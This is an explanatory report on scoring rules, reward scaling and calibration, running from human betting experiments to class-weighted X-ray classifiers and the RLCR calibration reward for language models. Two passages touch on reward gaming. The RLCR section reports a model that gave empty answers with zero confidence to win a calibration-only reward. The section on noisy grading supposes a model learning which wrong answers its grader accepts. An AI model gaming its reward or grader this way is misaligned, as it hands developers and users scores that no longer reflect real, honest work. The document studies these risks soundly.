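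A similar result holds when the forecast is a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature. *Incentivizing Information Acquisition* (Wu, 2024) shows that a designer with a fixed budget often does best to pay all of it if the forecast lands within a set distance of the truth, and nothing otherwise. This holds for normally distributed errors and several other common kinds, whatever the forecaster's costs. The designer gets the most precise estimate the budget can buy, but can't also get an honest statement of its precision, because the forecaster would state whatever precision pays best.

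### When the designer doesn't know the prior

The V-shaped rule can completely fail to reward gathering evidence if its kink is in the wrong place. Suppose the kink is at 0.5, and the forecaster starts at 0.7 and would move to either 0.9 or 0.5 after a search. Both beliefs lie on the same straight arm of the V, so the search adds nothing to the expected score. Under a quadratic rule with the same range, the search would add 0.04. This is a serious problem for a developer who trains one model on thousands of questions, since the model will start out almost sure of some answers and with no idea about others.

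Li and colleagues prove that if the designer must choose a rule without knowing the prior, the quadratic rule's worst case is within a factor of 32 of the best that any rule can guarantee. This bound is too loose to decide between two reasonable rules, but it implies that no single rule avoids the quadratic rule's weakness with faint signals.

Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, get sharper answers by capping the payment that an honest forecaster expects instead of each individual payment. This lets in the logarithmic rule, which the stricter cap excludes. If the designer knows exactly what the forecaster could learn, a V-shaped rule is again optimal. They then consider a forecaster who can keep collecting evidence, and look for the smooth rule that gives the best incentive in the worst case. The answer depends on how much new evidence moves the forecaster's belief:

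- If the designer knows only a minimum amount by which each new piece of evidence moves the belief, the same at every belief, the quadratic rule is the unique optimum. The worst case is wherever φ is least curved, and the quadratic rule has no weak spot because its curvature is constant.
- If the evidence consists of coin flips, the logarithmic rule is the unique optimum. Flips move a belief less when it is near 0 or 1, and the logarithmic rule's extra curvature there exactly makes up for it.

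With coin flips, the quadratic rule still gives a stronger incentive than the logarithmic rule for beliefs between about 0.24 and 0.76, but at a belief of 0.05 it gives only about a quarter as much. Neyman and colleagues found a different optimum for coin flips because they minimised the average error for a given average payment, rather than maximising the weakest incentive under a cap.

Beliefs also change while a forecaster works, so a rule that suits the starting belief may not suit later ones. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023) gives the example of an analyst who searches a company's accounts for a red flag. Each day without one makes the company look safer, and the analyst may decide to stop and report that all is well. Lowering the reward for that report as time passes makes the job less rewarding from the first day, so it may not keep the analyst searching.

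A single scored report at the end provably gets as much work from the forecaster as any more complicated scheme if finding nothing is uninformative, if any finding settles the question, or if there is only one kind of finding. Outside these cases, the designer may need rewards that change over time, for instance when the search is long enough and findings are inconclusive and can point either way.

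### Paying for a chosen amount of learning

A designer may want an expert to learn a particular amount rather than as much as possible. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Buying Opinions*, show that a contract can make the expert investigate exactly that much and report honestly, even though nobody else sees the investigation or its result. This works for any set of later beliefs that average to the prior, as long as none of them is complete certainty. Their model uses posterior-separable costs, as Tsakas's does.

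Suppose the expert starts at 0.5, has Shannon costs, and chooses between two reports, 0.9 and 0.1. The contract pays a bonus of w if the report is on the right side. The expert's best investigation then ends at a belief p above 0.5, or its mirror image 1 − p, where

w = κ ln(p/(1 − p))

With a bonus of 2.2κ, the expert investigates until their probability is exactly 0.9 or 0.1, so both reports are honest. A bonus of 0.85κ would bring them to 0.7 or 0.3, and 4.6κ to 0.99 or 0.01. Any positive bonus leads the expert to investigate at least a little, because the kink rewards even the smallest move away from 0.5. Under a quadratic rule, the expert doesn't investigate at all unless β exceeds 2κ.

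Whitmeyer and Zhang also prove that choosing how much the expert should learn fixes all the differences between the payments for different reports. The designer then can't choose the strength of the incentive separately, and can only raise or lower the payments for a given outcome by the same amount for every report.

Those adjustments determine how much the designer pays for the investigation, which costs the expert 0.37κ. If the contract can include penalties, the designer can pay 0.59κ for a right answer and charge 1.61κ for a wrong one, so the average payment equals the expert's cost. If payments can't go below zero, the expert collects the 2.2κ bonus 90% of the time, so the designer pays 1.98κ on average, more than five times the cost of the investigation.

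### If the designer misjudges the costs

The contract above depends on the designer knowing κ, which measures how burdensome the expert finds investigating. If κ is twice what the designer thinks, a bonus meant to produce a belief of 0.9 produces one of 0.75. If κ is half what the designer thinks, the expert reaches 0.988. In both cases the expert reports 0.9, because that is the closest report the contract offers. A strictly proper rule is safer, since the expert's report will match their belief even if the designer has misjudged how much the expert will investigate.

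How much a larger reward improves accuracy also depends on the form of the costs. With Shannon costs, doubling the bonus from 2.2κ to 4.4κ reduces the expert's chance of being wrong from 10% to 1.2%. With coin flips at a fixed price, doubling β reduces the typical error by about 16%. People's accuracy in the ball-counting experiment also rose slowly as the prize grew. An AI system's returns may not follow either formula, so a developer would do better to measure how much the system searches or reasons at several values of β.

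### Risk and unreliable outcomes

Most of these results also assume risk neutrality, meaning that the forecaster cares only about the average payment. A risk-averse expert wants extra pay to accept large bonuses and penalties, so the designer must pay more than the cost of learning. Risk aversion can also lead an expert to misreport under a normally proper rule. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) examines which rules still make truthful reporting optimal and which of those best encourage learning. Risk neutrality is a more natural assumption for RL, which in its basic form maximises average reward.

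The last assumption is that the designer eventually learns the true outcome. Whitmeyer and Zhang admit that this is hard to justify in some settings. Baseball teams, for instance, pay scouts a bonus if a player they recommended makes the team, which depends on the team's own judgment. They note that such contracts can rule out some kinds of learning and can distort the decision itself. If the designer has no information except the expert's report, the designer cannot reward learning at all.

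Grading errors weaken the incentive to gather evidence and change the best report. Suppose a grader records the wrong outcome 10% of the time at random, and the designer applies the quadratic rule to the grader's verdict. A forecaster with a belief of 0.9 then does best by reporting 0.82, the probability that the grader will record a yes. The search that leads to a belief of 0.9 or 0.1 is worth 0.10β instead of 0.16β, and at β = 1 the coin-flipping expert flips the coin 31 times instead of 39. A designer who knows the error rate can correct for both effects by converting the reports back to beliefs and raising β.

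That correction no longer works if the forecaster can predict the grader's mistakes. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025), which studies experts paid according to a noisy test, assumes that the expert can learn about the test result only by learning about the truth. This is reasonable when the expert and the grader don't know each other's sources, but doubtful when one language model grades another over many rounds of training. The model being trained could learn which wrong answers the grader tends to accept, and a larger β would then increase its reward for studying the grader as well as the question.

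## Laboratory experiments with people, and why larger stakes can shift reports

Under the quadratic rule, a report of 0.5 pays the same whether the claim proves true or false. For any other report, the payment depends on the outcome, and a larger scale β widens the gap between the two possible payments. A risk-neutral forecaster ignores this gap, but many people will accept a lower average payment in exchange for less risk, so a larger reward can give them a reason to move their reports toward 0.5.

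### How far a risk-averse forecaster shades

Economists describe this attitude with a utility function that rises more slowly as the payment grows. A convenient one is constant absolute risk aversion,

u(z) = −e^(−θz)

where z is the payment and θ now measures risk aversion (it was a coin's bias in the last section). As θ approaches zero, the forecaster becomes risk neutral. With belief p and a quadratic rule at scale β, the forecaster chooses the report r that minimises

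p·e^(θβ(1 − r)²) + (1 − p)·e^(θβr²)

Setting the derivative to zero and taking logarithms gives

**logit r = logit p − θβ(2r − 1)**

where logit x = ln(x/(1 − x)). The last term pulls the report toward 0.5 from either side. Only the product θβ matters, so multiplying the payments by ten has the same effect as making the forecaster ten times as risk averse.

| Belief | Report, θβ = 0.1 | Report, θβ = 1 | Report, θβ = 4 |
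|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.595 | 0.567 | 0.534 |
| 0.80 | 0.791 | 0.720 | 0.615 |
| 0.95 | 0.946 | 0.896 | 0.738 |
| 0.99 | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.854 |

A forecaster with θβ = 1 would accept a sure 0.38β instead of a coin flip between nothing and β, and one with θβ = 4 would accept a sure 0.17β.

Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, derive the corresponding formula for the logarithmic rule, logit r = logit p/(1 + θβ). For a belief of 0.8, the report is 0.67 at θβ = 1 and 0.57 at θβ = 4, so the logarithmic rule causes more shading than the quadratic rule at the same scale.

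They also prove that risk-averse forecasters shade their reports toward 0.5 under a broad class of symmetric proper rules. The effect of larger payments on this shading depends on relative risk aversion, a person's aversion to gambling a given share of the payment rather than a given sum. If it rises with the payment, as in the exponential model above, larger payments increase shading. If it stays constant, they have no effect, and if it falls, they bring reports closer to the truth. So theory alone can't settle whether to pay people more or less.

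In the exponential case, a larger β moves the report further from the belief, whereas in the earlier example of raters who like confidence, it brought the report closer. A designer who faces both problems therefore can't fix both by changing β.

### Paying ten times as much

Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, tested how the size of rewards affects reports. They ran the experiment in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, where the exchange rate let them offer large rewards. Their 301 subjects were current or former university students. Each subject considered 30 results of rolling two ten-sided dice, such as a number between 1 and 25, whose true probabilities were known. For each result, the subject picked one of 149 pairs of payments. The pairs came from a quadratic rule, so each choice effectively reported a probability.

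In the control group, the rule paid up to 4,000 CFA francs, or about $9. A second group could earn up to 40,000, slightly more than a graduate's average monthly starting salary. A third group saw the high payments but knew they were imaginary, and received a flat 3,000 francs. The results below are for the ten events with the simplest descriptions.

| Group | Slope of reports against true probabilities, near 0.5 | Reports below about 7% or above 93%, out of 10 |
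|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.74 | 1.1 |
| High pay | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Imaginary pay | 0.90 | 2.1 |
| Honest reporting | 1 | 2 |

The highly paid subjects almost never gave an extreme report, even for events with a 3% or 5% chance. Armantier and Treich conclude that their subjects' relative risk aversion rose with the payment.

The exponential model predicts the size of the change fairly closely. In that model the slope at 0.5 is 1/(1 + θβ/2), so the control group's slope of 0.74 implies θβ of about 0.7. With ten times the pay, the model predicts a slope of 0.22, and the measured slope was 0.29. Under constant relative risk aversion, the slope would have stayed at 0.74.

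Risk aversion doesn't explain all of the shading, though. Ten other events had the same probabilities but concerned the sum of the two dice, which made the probabilities harder to work out. The control group's slope for these was only 0.49, although the payments were the same. Armantier and Treich suggest that people treat hard-to-calculate probabilities as ambiguous and become more cautious.

Subjects offered imaginary pay were less biased on average but noisier. On the simple events, they put neighbouring probabilities in the wrong order 1.7 times on average, compared with 1.1 times in the control group. Someone averaging many reports might accept that noise to reduce the bias, but doing so makes less sense for someone who must rely on a single report.

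### Bonuses and side bets

A forecaster may also gain or lose from the event itself, like an analyst who owns the stock. Suppose the forecaster receives a bonus Δ if the event happens. The formula becomes

logit r = logit p − θβ(2r − 1) − θΔ

A risk-averse forecaster now reports a lower probability, because that raises the score when there is no bonus. A risk-neutral forecaster (θ = 0) ignores the bonus.

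Armantier and Treich paid one group a bonus of 2,000 francs if the event occurred, and another group 8,000. The scoring rule still paid up to 4,000. In theory, reports should match the truth only at a probability of 0.25 with the smaller bonus, and should be too low at every probability with the larger one. Reports for likely events did fall, more so with the larger bonus. But the effect was much weaker than predicted, because the fitted curves crossed the line of honest reporting at 0.43 with the smaller bonus and 0.39 with the larger one.

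Two more groups received 2,000 francs for each event and could bet any part of it that the event would happen. A winning bet paid back either double or quadruple the stake. When a bet pays back m times the stake, the theory predicts that a risk-averse forecaster who bets only part of the money will report a probability of 1/m, whatever they believe. The forecaster can move money between the two outcomes through either the bet or the report. At a report of 1/m, both move money at the same rate, so a change in belief affects only the size of the bet.

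The subjects' reports weren't that flat, but the subjects did tend to bet heavily on likely events while reporting lower probabilities than the control group. This is consistent with using the scoring rule as insurance against losing the bet. A bet the designer doesn't know about can therefore make a report misleading, and changing β won't reveal it.

### Paying in chances of a prize

The binarized scoring rule is meant to keep forecasters' risk attitudes from affecting their reports. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, Hossain and Okui (2013) pay a fixed prize if the forecaster's error, measured by a chosen loss function, is below a random number, and a smaller prize otherwise. If they use the Brier loss, draw the random number evenly between 0 and 1, and set the smaller prize to zero, the chance of winning with report r and outcome y is 1 − (r − y)².

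The only possible payments are the prize and nothing, so anyone who prefers the prize should maximise the chance of winning it. That chance is highest at r = p, so neither risk aversion nor the size of the prize should affect the report.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people respond this way. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a red urn rather than a blue one had been selected, for example 3 in 10. The students' first task in each of ten rounds was to state the chance that the urn was red. An honest answer repeated the number on the screen, so any other answer counted as a false report. The prize was $8.

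All the groups that gave reports were told that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. They differed in what else they learned:

| What participants learned about the rule | False reports |
|---|---|
| Full details, with the chances of winning for each possible report | 41.5% |
| The same, plus a calculator that combined those chances | 32.5% |
| A description of the procedure, without the chances | 24.5% |
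| No details | 21.7% |

Only 15% of the fully informed participants reported truthfully in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of those given no details. The fully informed group's false reports were off by about 17 percentage points on average. When the true chance wasn't 50%, 28% of that group's reports were false and moved toward 50%, compared with 6% in the group without details. Another group started without details but saw its chances of winning after each round. The share of its reports that were false rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.1% in the last two.

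With a belief of 0.8 that the urn is red, an honest report gives a 96% chance of winning if it is red and 36% if it is blue. A report of 0.7 changes these to 91% and 51%. Many people seem to like giving up five percentage points if the urn is red to gain 15 if it is blue, although their overall chance falls from 84% to 83%. On an $8 prize, that costs them eight cents on average. The calculator helped somewhat, which suggests that some participants had trouble combining the two chances. Measured risk attitudes didn't predict who misreported.

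Danz and colleagues checked whether the incentives themselves were responsible by offering 162 people the same pairs of chances without asking for a belief. Most didn't choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning, and they tended to choose pairs with similar chances in both cases.

The bias was large enough to change the conclusion of another experiment. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of gender and competition, in which participants estimated their chance of coming first in a group of four. When participants were not given details of the incentives, men's estimates were 15 points higher than women's after accounting for performance. When they were given the details, the gap was four points and no longer statistically significant.

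The participants given no details were still told that honesty gave them the best chance of winning the $8 prize, and most apparently believed it, so these results don't show that people report best without a reward. The study also never varied the size of the prize, so it shows the effect of explaining an incentive rather than of strengthening it.

### Restoring honesty when risk aversion is known

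If the designer knows θ, an ordinary payment can also make honesty optimal. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* proves that a rule is proper for a forecaster with exponential utility exactly when the transformed payments e^(−θs) come from the tangent lines of a positive concave function. In practice, the designer can start with any proper rule S that gives scores between 0 and 1, and pay

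s = −(1/θ) ln[1 − (1 − e^(−θ))S]

This is the guaranteed amount that the forecaster values as much as a lottery ticket with a chance S of winning 1, so it gives the same incentives as the binarized rule but doesn't require a lottery.

With θ = 4 and the quadratic score S = 1 − (r − y)², reporting 0.5 pays 0.75 for certain under the original rule but only 0.33 under the converted rule. An honest report of 0.8 under the converted rule pays 0.71 if the claim is true and 0.11 if it is false. This forecaster values that gamble the same as a certain 0.44, so the honest report is now better than the safe one.

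The correction can do harm if the designer has the wrong θ. A risk-neutral forecaster with a belief of 0.8 would report about 0.90 under the rule for θ = 1 and about 0.995 under the rule for θ = 4. The paper also shows that no ordinary payment rule avoids this problem. Among those that give a useful incentive, only versions of the last section's V-shaped rule with its kink at 0.5 are proper at every level of risk aversion, and they reveal only which side of 0.5 the belief is on.

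Even when θ is known, the rule that best encourages the forecaster to gather evidence has a kink at the prior and gives only a weak incentive for honesty, as in the risk-neutral case.

### What carries over to a trained model

Basic RL is risk neutral, so θ is zero by design. A larger β therefore creates no incentive to shade reports toward 0.5, and the Ouagadougou result doesn't apply to models trained this way.

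This depends on how the developer transforms the reward, if at all, before the training algorithm uses it. Training maximises the average of the transformed reward, so the transformation acts as the utility function. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number or adding the same amount to all of them is harmless, but clipping them may not be.

Suppose a developer counts any loss above 0.5 as 0.5, to avoid extreme penalties. Under the Brier rule with β = 0.5, no loss exceeds 0.5, so the cap has no effect. With β = 1, a model with a belief of 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.132 if it reports honestly and 0.100 if it reports 1. Under this cap, doubling β from 0.5 to 1 makes 1 the best report for every belief above 0.5, so the rule no longer rewards honesty.

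A lower limit on the loss has the opposite effect. If the developer counts every loss below 0.1 as 0.1, again with β = 1, the best report for a belief of 0.8 is 0.68. Rescaling rewards can also distort reports if the scaling factor depends on the rewards.

Armantier and Treich's bonus closely resembles the extra 1 that the combined reward y − k(r − y)² pays when the answer is right. This bonus doesn't affect the best report for a given answer as long as the reward is linear. But if a transformation made the model act like a forecaster with θ = 1, a belief of 0.8 at k = 1 would lead to a report of 0.56 with the bonus and 0.72 without it. A developer who transforms rewards should therefore check the whole reward, because a scoring term that is proper by itself may not stay proper as part of a transformed sum.

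The mistakes that Danz and colleagues found are weak evidence about gradient training. Their participants read about the incentives and chose what looked attractive. In ordinary training, the algorithm computes the rewards and adjusts the model's weights, so the model doesn't need to read or understand the scoring rule. Training can still go wrong, but not because the payoffs look unattractive.

The experiment is more relevant when a developer describes the scoring rule in a prompt. A model that has learned from human writing might hedge as people do, or it might follow the advice to be honest. A developer could test this with the urn task by giving the model a known probability, asking it to report that probability with and without the payoff table, and checking whether the table moves its answers toward 50%.

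## A pneumonia classifier: what loss weights change in a neural network

Economists test theories of attention by changing what people are paid and seeing how their answers change. Andrew Caplin, Daniel Martin and Philip Marx ran the same kind of test on a neural network that reads chest X-rays for pneumonia. They changed the loss function, the formula the network is trained to minimise, instead of pay. This has an advantage over experiments with people, because the experimenter knows the loss function exactly but has to guess how much a person values money.

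The researchers varied the class weight, which makes errors on one kind of case count more than errors on another. Developers often use class weights when one class is rare or when missing it is dangerous. Here, only about 1.3% of the X-rays carry a pneumonia label, and missing pneumonia is dangerous.

### Why weighting distorts the report

Suppose the loss is logarithmic and the developer multiplies it by w for X-rays that show pneumonia. A network with belief p that reports r then has an expected loss of

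−wp ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r)

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives the best report:

**r = wp/(wp + 1 − p)**

The weight multiplies the odds by w. With w = 9, a belief of 0.1 (odds of 1 to 9) becomes a report of 0.5 (even odds). With w = 99, an X-ray with only the average risk of pneumonia gets a report of 0.56.

In *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022), Caplin, Martin and Marx prove that the same formula holds for the Brier rule and any other differentiable, strictly proper rule. Unlike the scale β, the weight w multiplies only the part of the rule that applies to positive cases, so the weighted rule is no longer proper. (GRPO's normalization of rewards can cause a similar tilt, which a later section covers.)

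Anyone who knows w can undo the distortion:

**p = r/(r + w(1 − r))**

A report of 0.5 at w = 9 converts back to an estimated probability of 0.1. The weight isn't needed for making cautious decisions, either. If a network is trained with w = 99, a hospital that follows up every report above 0.5 is following up every patient whose estimated probability of pneumonia is above 1%. It could do the same with honest reports and a threshold of 1%.

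### Calibration before and after the correction

The 2022 experiment used 112,120 chest X-rays with automatically generated disease labels. The network was a DenseNet, a 121-layer image classifier, which had already learned to recognise ordinary photographs. Caplin, Martin and Marx trained 400 copies at each of three weights, w = 1, 9 and 99, and averaged the reports of 80 copies for each X-ray. (They write the weights as shares, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99.)

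They then grouped the X-rays into ten bins by report and checked calibration in each bin. The reports were close to calibrated at w = 1 and increasingly inflated at w = 9 and w = 99. The inflation followed the formula closely, and after the correction all three sets of reports were close to calibrated. The paper shows this in graphs with logarithmic axes and gives no ECE, so the size of the remaining errors is hard to judge.

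The correction removes only the distortion that the weight causes. Single deep networks are often overconfident even when trained with a proper loss, and the 2022 paper suggests that the formula probably worked so well here because many copies were averaged. A developer with one network may also need to recalibrate it on fresh data.

### Did the network also learn something different?

A network could be perfectly calibrated after the correction even if the weights had changed what it learned. For example, it might have learned to recognise only the most obvious cases and still be calibrated, like the forecaster who says 30% every morning. The 2022 paper left open whether the weights affect learning, and Caplin, Martin and Marx examined this in *Modeling Machine Learning* (2025), using weights of 2.3, 9 and 99.

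Their method is revealed preference, which infers what someone wanted or knew from the options they chose and passed over. *Rationalizable learning* (2025), by the same three economists, studies how much an observer can infer about learning from choices alone. That depends on how strong the observer's assumptions are and how detailed the choices are. If a network outputs only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", an observer can't tell a belief of 0.6 from one of 0.9. An observer can learn more from a numerical report under weighted logarithmic loss, because every belief has its own best report.

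The test first groups the X-rays by the report they received, then checks whether replacing a group's shared report with any other number would lower the loss. If no replacement would, the network behaves as if it formed a belief and then chose the best report for it. The X-ray networks came very close to passing this check.

To remove the reporting incentive from the comparison, Caplin, Martin and Marx converted each set of reports back to beliefs, then worked out the best reports for those beliefs under each of the three loss functions. They could then score the beliefs learned at one weight by the loss function of another. If the weights had changed only the reports, all three sets of beliefs would score the same in each row below.

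| Loss function used for scoring | Beliefs learned at w = 2.3 | At w = 9 | At w = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 2.3 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| w = 9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| w = 99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

(Losses are multiplied by 100, and lower is better.)

The beliefs learned at the lowest weight had the lowest loss in every row. A developer who cared about the w = 99 loss would therefore have done better by training at w = 2.3 and converting the reports afterwards.

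This contradicts capacity-constrained learning, a model in which the learner has a fixed set of ways to learn and picks the one that best suits its incentives. Under that model, the networks trained with a loss weight of 99 should have learned the way the networks trained at 2.3 did, because that way was available and better suited to their incentives. Caplin, Martin and Marx reject the model with p = 0.001.

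But training at w = 2.3 instead of 99 reduces the w = 99 loss only slightly, by less than 0.4%. It is fairer to compare both with a network that gives every X-ray the same report, based on the average rate of pneumonia. That network would have a loss of about 1.54. The networks trained at 99 improved on this by 0.17, and those trained at 2.3 improved on it by about 3% more than that.

Some of this difference could come from the averaging. Suppose two copies have beliefs of 1% and 5% about the same X-ray. Averaging their reports and converting the result back gives 2.9% at w = 2.3 but 2.0% at w = 99, even though the copies' beliefs are the same in both cases. The p-value also accounts only for chance in which X-rays were in the data, not for randomness in training.

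### Does the network act as if learning were costly?

Caplin, Martin and Marx also tested a looser model, in which the learner weighs lower losses against a cost of learning, as in rational inattention. For a network, this "pseudo-cost" stands for whatever makes training favour some solutions over others, and it need not be computing time or any other resource that someone spends.

An unobserved cost can explain why a single network didn't learn in a way that would have lowered its loss. It can't explain why two networks didn't lower their combined loss when swapping what they had learned would have done so, because the swap wouldn't change their combined cost.

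The X-ray networks barely passed this test. If the networks trained at 2.3 and 9 swapped beliefs, one loss would rise by 0.0000255 and the other would fall by 0.0000253. When the economists repeatedly resampled the data, all the conditions held in only 53% of the samples. They point out that the test was demanding, since matching the three sets of beliefs to the loss functions in any other order would have failed. Still, this is weak evidence that the network behaves as if learning took effort, and there is stronger evidence that the weights changed what it learned.

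### The same test on people

Caplin and colleagues developed the test of capacity-constrained learning for people. The capacity-constrained model predicts that accuracy stays the same when only the prize for a right answer varies. In the ball-counting task described earlier, accuracy rose with the prize, so the model fails the test.

Caplin and colleagues also rejected the model for counting dots and for recognising shapes. The effect was largest for dots, where people with the smallest prizes could have raised their earnings by about 24% of the maximum by being as attentive as they were for the largest. As with the angle task, they couldn't reject the model for checking equations, where people were already right more than 80% of the time with the smallest prize.

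People learned more as the prize grew, and a bigger prize scales up the whole reward, as β does. Raising w instead makes positive cases matter more relative to negative ones. So although the network learned slightly less as w grew, the X-ray result doesn't show that a stronger reward for honest reporting makes a network learn less.

### A larger effect with more classes

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found larger effects in networks that choose among many classes. They trained DenseNets to sort X-rays by disease, and vision transformers, a newer type of image network, to sort small photographs into 10 or 100 categories. For each task, they compared a version trained with one class given 99 times the weight of any other with a version trained without weights, whose probabilities they adjusted afterwards. They ran each version five times and scored both by the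 weighted loss.

| Class with extra weight | Trained with the weight | Adjusted afterwards | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Lung infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat (10 categories) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple tree (100 categories) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

On every task except infiltration, even the worst run without weights beat the best run with them. The effect on final classifications was smaller. A weighted measure of correct classifications rose by 5.8% for pneumonia and 0.1% for cats, and didn't change for enlarged hearts or infiltration. The adjustment is essential, because without it, the unweighted networks did worse on the weighted loss than networks trained with the weights.

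Autor and colleagues scored each run separately, so averaging across copies can't explain their result. However, they didn't recalibrate the networks trained with loss weights before scoring them. If those networks were more overconfident than the unweighted ones, some of the gap would come from worse reporting instead of worse learning. Recalibrating both versions on fresh data would help separate the two.

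### Why weighting could weaken learning

With w = 99, a network reports 0.99 for a belief of 0.5 and 0.999 for a belief of 0.9. Learning enough to move from one belief to the other barely changes the report, so it doesn't reduce the loss much. Autor and colleagues argue that weights discourage learning in this way.

For two classes, the curvature of the expected score shows how large the effect is. If the two weights always add up to the same total, then at w = 99 the curvature is

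1.98/(1 + 98p)

times what it is without weighting. At a belief of 0.5, a small improvement in the belief is worth only 4% as much as it would be in unweighted training, and at 0.1 it is worth 18% as much. At 0.01 the value is the same, and at 0.001 it is 80% higher. Since pneumonia is so rare, most of the X-rays probably have beliefs of around 0.01 or less, where weighting does little to discourage learning. That may be one reason the effect with two classes was so small. Autor and colleagues suggest another, that the harm grows with the complexity of the task.

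Multiplying the whole loss by a larger number probably wouldn't restore the lost incentive. Autor and colleagues point out that developers would normally offset such a change by adjusting the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network's weights. Adam, the algorithm used to train the X-ray networks, does much of this automatically because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradients.

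This is a problem for the comparison with rational inattention. If training balanced the loss against a fixed pseudo-cost, multiplying the loss by ten should make the network learn more. If training simply follows the gradient, the scale of the loss should matter little unless there is another term, such as a penalty on large weights. Neither experiment varied the scale on its own, so they don't show which description is right.

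All the networks in these experiments learned from labelled images and couldn't choose what to look up or which question to answer, so applying the results to a language model trained with RL is an inference. The results still suggest that a developer who considers some errors worse than others should first try training with a proper rule, then consider how bad each kind of error is when deciding how to act on the reports.

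## RLCR: adding a calibration score to the reward for correct answers

Unlike the X-ray networks, a language model writes the answers it rates, so rewarding accurate ratings can also change its answers. One safeguard is to lock the answer before the reward applies, as Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) did in *Rewarding Doubt*.

### Rewarding only the confidence

Bani-Harouni and colleagues have Llama-3-8B answer a trivia question and then add its confidence in the answer, a whole number from 0 to 10. Training treats the answer as fixed and rewards only the confidence, using the logarithmic rule. Because the rule's penalties have no limit, the researchers count a 0 as 0.1% and a 10 as 99.9%. A wrong answer then has a loss of 6.9 at a confidence of 10 and 2.3 at 9, so reporting 10 is best only when the model's probability of being correct is above about 97.8%.

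On the trivia questions, ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and accuracy stayed at 63.1%. AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, rose from 0.59 to 0.86. Guessing would give 0.5. On medical exam questions from outside the training data, ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On commonsense questions, ECE barely changed, although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

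Like any reward for calibration alone, this one gives the model no credit for being right. Holding the answers fixed keeps this from doing harm, but it also means training can't improve them.

Damani and colleagues tested training without that safeguard by taking a model already trained for correctness and rewarding its whole response, including the answer, with only a Brier score. Accuracy fell to zero because the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which earned a perfect score.

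Applying the same reward only to the part of the response after the answer kept accuracy at 62.0%, with an ECE of 0.08. But AUROC was only 0.53, so the model's reported confidence barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. The Brier loss of 0.24 was what the model would have got by reporting 62% every time.

### The combined reward and its theorem

Damani and colleagues' own method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), rewards the answer and the confidence together. They presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, analyses what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence. Its reward is

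y − (r − y)²

RLCR uses the combined reward from the first section with a calibration weight of k = 1. At a stated confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81.

The main theorem says that the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its belief in that answer truthfully. The proof is short. An answer with belief p and report r has an expected reward of

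p − [p(1 − p) + (r − p)²] = **p² − (r − p)²**

If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports confidence r, the expected reward is p² − (r − p)². For any answer, the best report is r = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the best answer is the one most likely to be correct.

Suppose a model has two candidate answers and believes they have a 0.6 and a 0.3 probability of being correct. If it reports those probabilities honestly, the answers score 0.36 and 0.09 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0, so the strategy that ruined the calibration-only model now scores worse than either honest answer.

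Damani and colleagues prove the same result for other proper rules, provided that the reward for a right answer is large enough. At any given report, it must be at least as large as the loss on a right answer minus the loss on a wrong one. For the Brier rule this difference is 1 − 2r, which is at most 1, so equal weighting only just meets the condition. The logarithmic rule can't meet the condition at any positive weight, because its loss on a right answer grows without limit as r approaches 0.

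*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) gives another way to understand the equal weighting. Suppose a user acts on an answer only if the stated confidence is at least t, and then gains 1 − t if the answer is right and loses t if it is wrong. The user's average net gain over all values of t from 0 to 1 is exactly half the RLCR reward. The reward therefore gives cautious users, who set a high t, the same weight as bold users, who set a low one.

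### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem establishes how answers rank, but the strength of the incentive to find a better one varies with the chance of being right. Under a correctness-only reward, raising that chance by 0.1 always adds 0.1 to the expected reward. Under RLCR, raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 adds 0.18, but raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 adds only 0.02. In theory, RLCR shifts effort from questions the model will probably get wrong to those it will probably get right.

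This shift may not affect an overconfident model early in training. At a fixed report r, the reward for a right answer is 2r higher than for a wrong one. A model that always reports 90% therefore gets 1.8 more for a right answer than for a wrong one, even on hard questions. The difference shrinks only as the model learns to report low confidence.

The theorem also takes each p as given, although the model's own reasoning produces it. Suppose a model gives an answer a 0.5 probability of being correct, and a check would move that probability to either 0.9 or 0.1. If the model has no alternative answer to switch to, the check doesn't change the expected reward when only correctness is rewarded. Under RLCR, the check raises the expected reward from 0.25 to 0.41. RLCR therefore gives the model a reason to check answers that it won't change.

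### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. Answering a question normally requires two particular paragraphs. A third of the questions included both, a third only one and a third neither, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence. They compared this model with one rewarded only for correctness, which they asked for a confidence only at test time. In a separate experiment, they trained on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

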